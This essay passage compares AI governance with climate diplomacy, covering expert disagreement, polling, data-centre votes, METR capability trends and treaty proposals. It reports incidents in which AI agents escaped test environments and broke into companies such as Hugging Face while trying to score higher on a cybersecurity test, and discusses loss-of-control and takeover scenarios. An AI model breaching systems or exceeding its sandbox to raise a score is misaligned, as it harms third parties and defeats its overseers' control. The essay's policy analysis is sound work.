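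But some people who know the arguments well still disagree. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and AI experts to discuss the danger at length. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other. The groups also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views together, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

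The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition, published in February. They concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently, but that AI was improving in relevant areas, such as working unsupervised, and that experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was. They also described a dilemma for governments, which may choose ineffective rules if they act on thin evidence and leave people exposed if they wait for better evidence.

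Climate negotiators had stronger evidence at every stage. Even at Rio, scientists were certain that greenhouse gases would warm the Earth, and their highest estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was only three times their lowest. The estimates of the two groups of AI forecasters differed by a factor of about 170. Doubt about whether people were already warming the climate had shrunk by Kyoto and almost disappeared by Paris.

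AI has no equivalent of the greenhouse effect, a mechanism that nearly all experts accept and can calculate. The percentages given for the risk of AI catastrophe are judgements, whereas climate scientists could test their models against a century of temperature records. The break-ins of July 2026 showed that AI agents can act outside the limits their developers set, but whether this could lead to catastrophe remains in dispute.

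A politician who doubts AI catastrophe in 2026 can cite respected researchers in good faith, whereas one who denied human-caused warming in 2015 had to ignore nearly all the evidence. Anyone who wanted to spread doubt about AI would therefore have little need to manufacture it, and such a campaign would be hard to tell from an honest debate.

### Wide concern and low priority

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in August 2023, and was 50% in June 2025. Nearly all of the rise came after December 2022, as ChatGPT spread and the company heads signed their statement about extinction. Americans are unusually worried. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025, the median share who were more concerned than excited was 34%, and in South Korea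 it was 16%.

Americans were still worried in 2026. In April, 51.9% of respondents to Chapman University's yearly survey of fears said they were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, the third most common fear, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports that in early October half of adults were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year.

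Very few people name AI when asked for the country's most important problem. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for it. The closest is the advancement of computers and technology, which 1% named in September 2026. The same share named the environment, pollution or climate change. Some people who fear losing their jobs to AI may be counted under unemployment instead, but only 1% named that category.

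Voters gave AI and climate similar weight in the congressional elections of November 2026. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked registered voters how important 16 issues were to their vote:

| Very important to their vote | All voters | Republican supporters | Democratic supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 84% | 82% | 88% |
| Artificial intelligence | 44% | 34% | 54% |
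| Environment and climate policy | 41% | 15% | 66% |

Like climate change, AI therefore causes wide concern but is a low priority. The parties' supporters are less divided over AI, with a gap of 20 points compared with 51 on climate. Pew Research Center (2026) also found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. American opinion on climate split as voters followed their party leaders, and the same could happen with AI once the parties take clearer positions.

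### The vote against data centres

Data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI, attracted much more attention in the campaign than AI safety did. In the spring, only 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three main concerns. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in an NBC exit poll in November, 23% of voters said data centres had been "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% said they had been a "major" factor.

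Poll answers about voters' concerns depend heavily on the question. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an NBC poll from October in which only 3% called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. CBS News (2026) reports that when voters in another exit poll chose their top issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. A voter can consider data centres a major factor and still care more about several other issues.

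Voters were much clearer on the 41 local ballot measures about data centres, most of which proposed to ban, pause or restrict them. Reason counts 39 results against data centres, while Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* counts 40. Politicians had begun to respond before the vote. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he said it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Abbott lost to his Democratic opponent, who had said the pause was not a real one.

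This was probably not a vote about the dangers of advanced AI. In an August survey of 1,000 Americans, reported in Talking Points Memo, 65% opposed building data centres in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

Voters find it easier to oppose a data centre than to support a fuel tax, because the tax makes their fuel more expensive, while blocking a data centre costs them almost nothing and may spare them noise and higher bills. But if one county refuses a data centre, the developer may just build it in the next county or abroad, much as Kyoto's limits moved some emissions to countries without limits. Many bans together could slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, though they would not require companies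 to make AI safer.

### Opinion and policy after the 2026 break-ins

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. In September, OpenAI reported that its agents had also probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press.

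Polls from before and after OpenAI's first disclosure show little sign that public opinion changed. The figures on data centres from before the disclosure come from *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026).

| What people answered | Before 21 July | After 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing technology is the most important problem | 1% (April), under 0.5% (May to July) | 1% (August and September) |
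| They oppose a data centre in their area | About 70% (published in May) | 65% (August), 76% (voters, November) |
| They fear AI's effect on the economy | 49.7% afraid or very afraid (April) | 50% very concerned (October) |

Only the first row compares answers to the same question. Gallup finished its July survey on the 19th, two days before OpenAI's disclosure, and the small rise that followed only restored the April figure. The other two rows compare results from different pollsters and wordings, so a change of several points either way might not show. None of these questions mentions the break-ins, and answers to a direct question about them would be better evidence.

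A weak public reaction would not be surprising, since the break-ins took place inside computer networks and had no visible victims. Even Britain's long heatwave of 2026 had only a small effect on public attention to the environment.

People inside the industry reacted more strongly. Altman called the Hugging Face breach the first he had felt "viscerally", and later said that companies might have to slow AI development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios. The employees' letter appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Its organisers had probably started work before the disclosure, since they had more than a thousand signatures on the first day, but the breach may have made some people more willing to sign.

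The US government did less. In September, Senator Josh Hawley began investigating OpenAI over the breach. At the end of that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, with no legal force, on internal controls and outside audits. Trump had rejected new AI guardrails about two weeks earlier, after both the July disclosures and Amodei's essay.

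## How much time AI leaves for agreement

President Trump and the six companies signed their accord ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins. Climate negotiators took 23 years to get from the Rio summit to the Paris Agreement, and countries now renew their pledges every five years. Whether the pace of climate negotiations would be fast enough for AI depends on how much AI advances in the meantime and on whether governments could repair the damage if they acted too late.

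### Fifteen doublings between pledges

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR expects an AI agent to succeed half the time. METR used to estimate that this horizon doubled every seven months, but several readings from 2026 put the doubling time at about four. If either rate simply continued, the horizon would grow by these factors:

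| Period | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 3.3 |
| 39 months (UNFCCC, from mandate to entry into force) | 860 | 48 |
| 5 years (between Paris pledges) | 33,000 | 380 |
| 23 years (Rio to Paris) | 590 billion billion | 740 billion |

These figures are extrapolations, not forecasts. Starting from 16-hour tasks, five years of growth would lead to tasks that take one person about 260 years of full-time work at the faster rate, or about three years at the slower rate. The last row is absurd at either rate, because no trend like this could continue for as long as the climate talks did.

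The starting point is uncertain too. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but possibly by anything from 0 to 60%.

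The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10% across several reanalyses, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubled every horizon would leave the doubling time unchanged.

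But even when the doubling time is steady, some doublings are harder than others. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

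The recent pace may also not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post, put it at about tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, but predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Companies could multiply their spending on it quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but once it is a large part, that spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

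### Newer figures from inside the companies

METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. They concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considered this figure very uncertain. If AI speeds up AI research, doubling times could shorten further.

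Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The underlying index also covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the gain.

AI did worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The full title of METR's own account of these results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

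The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's time horizon is a misleading measure of real work. He says that tests favour tidy tasks with a clear right answer, and that the tasks AI can reliably complete inside OpenAI are far shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. He also finds that the length of the tasks AI could complete there grew much more slowly between June and October.

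The company's own figures partly support him. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives its agents' estimated success rate on real research tasks:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents still failed at more than half of the shorter tasks. But they did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that the length of task they could manage at these low success rates doubled in less than seven months. Naam's comparison uses an 80% success rate, and progress at that rate of success may be slower. AI seems less capable on real work than on the tests, but it is still improving much faster than governments negotiate.

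### If the slow forecasts are right

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and distinguishes between inventing methods, turning them into useful products, and adopting those products, each of which has its own limits. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, and a hospital cannot adopt an AI system as fast as a company can release one. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse. They worry that drastic measures against superintelligence would concentrate power and do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

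Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 also thought AGI could be decades away. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, assuming it did, put its arrival in 2050. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The institute's standard for AGI was demanding, requiring AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

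If AGI arrives around 2050, governments have about as long as climate negotiators took to get from Rio to Paris. They would have time to try a weak agreement, see it fail and write another, so the climate precedent would fit AI fairly well.

Other people think the decisive period could be much shorter. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants development to pause. Zvi sees a somewhat under 50% chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it has no fallback in case things take longer.

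The slow and fast views differ partly over where the danger would start. Hospitals and banks that adopt AI cautiously can delay the harm that comes from its wide use, but they cannot prevent an accident inside an AI company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test.

### Harms that allow a second attempt

Climate damage mostly grows gradually. A government that acts 20 years late still prevents some of it, because 2.1°C of warming is less harmful than 2.8°C. Late action can also reduce many AI harms. If automated systems reject loan applicants unfairly or push young workers out of jobs, legislators can see the harm and change the rules, although they cannot give people back the years they lost.

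Loss of control is different because developers might have no chance to fix their mistake if an AI system far more capable than people resisted correction. Suppose a set of rules has a 70% chance of preventing a particular harm. The chance that governments end up with rules that work rises to 91% if they can recover from a failure and try once more with the same odds, but stays at 70% if the first failure is final. A process that corrects itself every five years, as the Paris Agreement is supposed to, is much less useful when governments can't try again.

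The contrast is only partial. An overshoot could set off the collapse of an ice sheet, which would also be irreversible. Some irreversible events in AI would also fall well short of catastrophe. For example, a company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, even if someone later finds a dangerous use for them.

Smaller failures, such as the July break-ins, may come before a large one and give governments time to react. But nobody knows whether failures will grow gradually enough for governments to learn the right lesson, or whether companies will notice and disclose them.

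### Acting on thin evidence

The International AI Safety Report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting for better evidence. AI can improve faster than scientists can study its effects. If governments wait, a sudden jump in capability could leave them no time to reduce the risk.

Climate negotiators faced the same choice at Rio, but when the IPCC published each assessment, the climate system still worked as it had when scientists began to study it. A careful study of an AI model may take a year, and by then the company has replaced the model.

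Better tests would help, but people disagree about who should have to prove what. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) contrasts two answers. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will need proof of danger, and suggests designing tests that would unambiguously persuade them, such as a trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide evidence of safety. A company that could not settle the question would then have to stop, whereas under Righetti's approach it could continue. But the UK's AI Security Institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, so a strict requirement to prove safety could block almost every system.

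Governments can also agree in advance what to do if certain evidence appears. They might decide now to call a halt if a model copies itself to outside computers in a test. That saves negotiating time later, provided the test measures the right thing and the company reports the result.

Early rules may also regulate the wrong thing. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations, largely after ChatGPT appeared. Many treaty proposals would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computation, because inspectors can count chips. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. If better methods halved the computation needed every year, a company could train the same model after five years with 1/32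 of the computation, which could put it below a fixed threshold.

The UNFCCC's 1992 list of industrialised countries shaped who had to cut emissions long after China had become the largest emitter. The risk of locking in a mistake like this is a good reason to make early rules easy to revise. It is a weaker reason to wait, because countries that benefit from having no rules will defend that arrangement too.

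### Who already has something to lose

The political scientist Oran Young argued in *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989) that governments agree more easily when they cannot tell how the rules will affect them, because they then have reason to prefer rules that are fair whatever position they end up in. That uncertainty had gone before the climate talks began, since coal companies already had mines, power stations and the support of some senators in 1989.

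It may be passing for AI too. Tom's Hardware reported after first-quarter results that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other long-term assets in 2026, 77% more than the year before. Anthropic's stock market flotation has also given outside shareholders a stake in its growth. These companies, their lenders and their shareholders would lose money if a treaty banned large training runs.

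AI chips create less lock-in than a coal plant with a 40-year life, because companies typically write them off over about five or six years. A limit on the largest training runs would also still let owners use their chips to run existing models. But the companies would resist a limit even after their present chips were worthless, because their share prices depend on future growth.

Governments also know their positions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the best American models about seven months ahead of China's. Chris McGuire, a former US security official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A leader wants to keep its lead and a close follower wants time to catch up, so neither is negotiating behind Young's veil of uncertainty.

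Talks on AI would have been easier in 2023, but they would probably still be easier now than later, because spending is growing and no large workforce yet depends on building the most dangerous systems.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, and the New Delhi summit a year later gave more attention to the benefits of AI. No summit has produced limits on AI. The closest climate equivalent is the 1989 conference at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, where ministers agreed that industrialised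 countries should stabilise their emissions but did not set a firm date.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel resembles the IPCC, although it is supposed to report every year. Its mandate excludes military AI. The dialogue resembles a COP, but it has no treaty to carry out.

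Some countries have signed a binding treaty, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy. It is a framework convention like the UNFCCC, but governments need not apply it to national security, and it does not limit how capable AI may become.

The White House accord of September 2026 is an agreement between one government and its own companies. It most resembles the voluntary measures President Clinton adopted in 1993 after his energy tax failed.

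The talks between the United States and China matter most because these two countries lead the field. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

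The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This extends a 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), used broader language about keeping AI under human control. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips.

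As with Obama and Xi's joint announcement of 2014, the two largest players moved first. But that announcement named targets, while the Shenzhen promise contains nothing an outsider could measure. Even the warning channel needs further work. Paul Triolo, an adviser on China and technology, told VOA that both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. The leaders were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

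Governments have taken no step on AI that matches the UN resolution of December 1990, which opened negotiations on a climate treaty, the UNFCCC. AI negotiations are therefore still where climate negotiations were between 1988 and 1990. If governments opened talks in January 2027 and moved as fast as they did on the UNFCCC, which set no binding limits on emissions, a treaty would take effect in April 2030.

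### Writing an agreement that can keep up

The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to study the ozone layer and left limits on harmful chemicals to a later agreement, the Montreal Protocol. Finke argues that AI develops too fast for this usual order and proposes reversing it, with a treaty that limits the computation used for training from the first day and leaves for later the question of when to relax the limit.

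A new organisation would then have five years to propose the conditions, which would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. None of the earlier treaties that Finke reviewed, from nuclear arms control to the Paris Agreement, specified conditions for ending the whole treaty.

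In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave the treaty on four months' notice, compared with a year under the Paris Agreement. Finke chose four months because that is about how long the fastest large data centre took to build. If a country outside the treaty began to catch up, members could respond before it overtook them. Short notice also makes it easier to leave for worse reasons, but a country might never join if it feared being trapped.

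The five-year term may also make Finke's treaty easier to negotiate, since by Fearon's argument countries haggle less over terms that will soon expire. Its weakness is that the limits would lapse at the end of the term without a new agreement, so a country that wanted them gone would only have to refuse every proposal. In Antalya, by contrast, the European Union could refuse a poor text because the Dubai decision would stay in force. Finke suggests letting a specified group of members approve the conditions if unanimity looks unlikely.

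A fixed limit on computation would grow weaker as AI methods improved. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil would have governments review the limit at least once a year, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think it may need revising every couple of months. If members had to ratify each revision, as they do amendments to the UNFCCC, they would immediately fall behind. The Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure for tightening limits on chemicals already in the treaty. If members cannot reach consensus, they can adopt new limits by a two-thirds majority, and these normally bind all members about six months later, including those who voted against them.

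Majority voting is of little use with only two main parties, since either could block a change or leave. The United States and China could instead agree on a formula in advance, such as lowering the limit by a fixed percentage each year unless both decided otherwise. Finke assumes that governments willing to sign such a treaty would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Bessent, by contrast, said after Shenzhen that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead.
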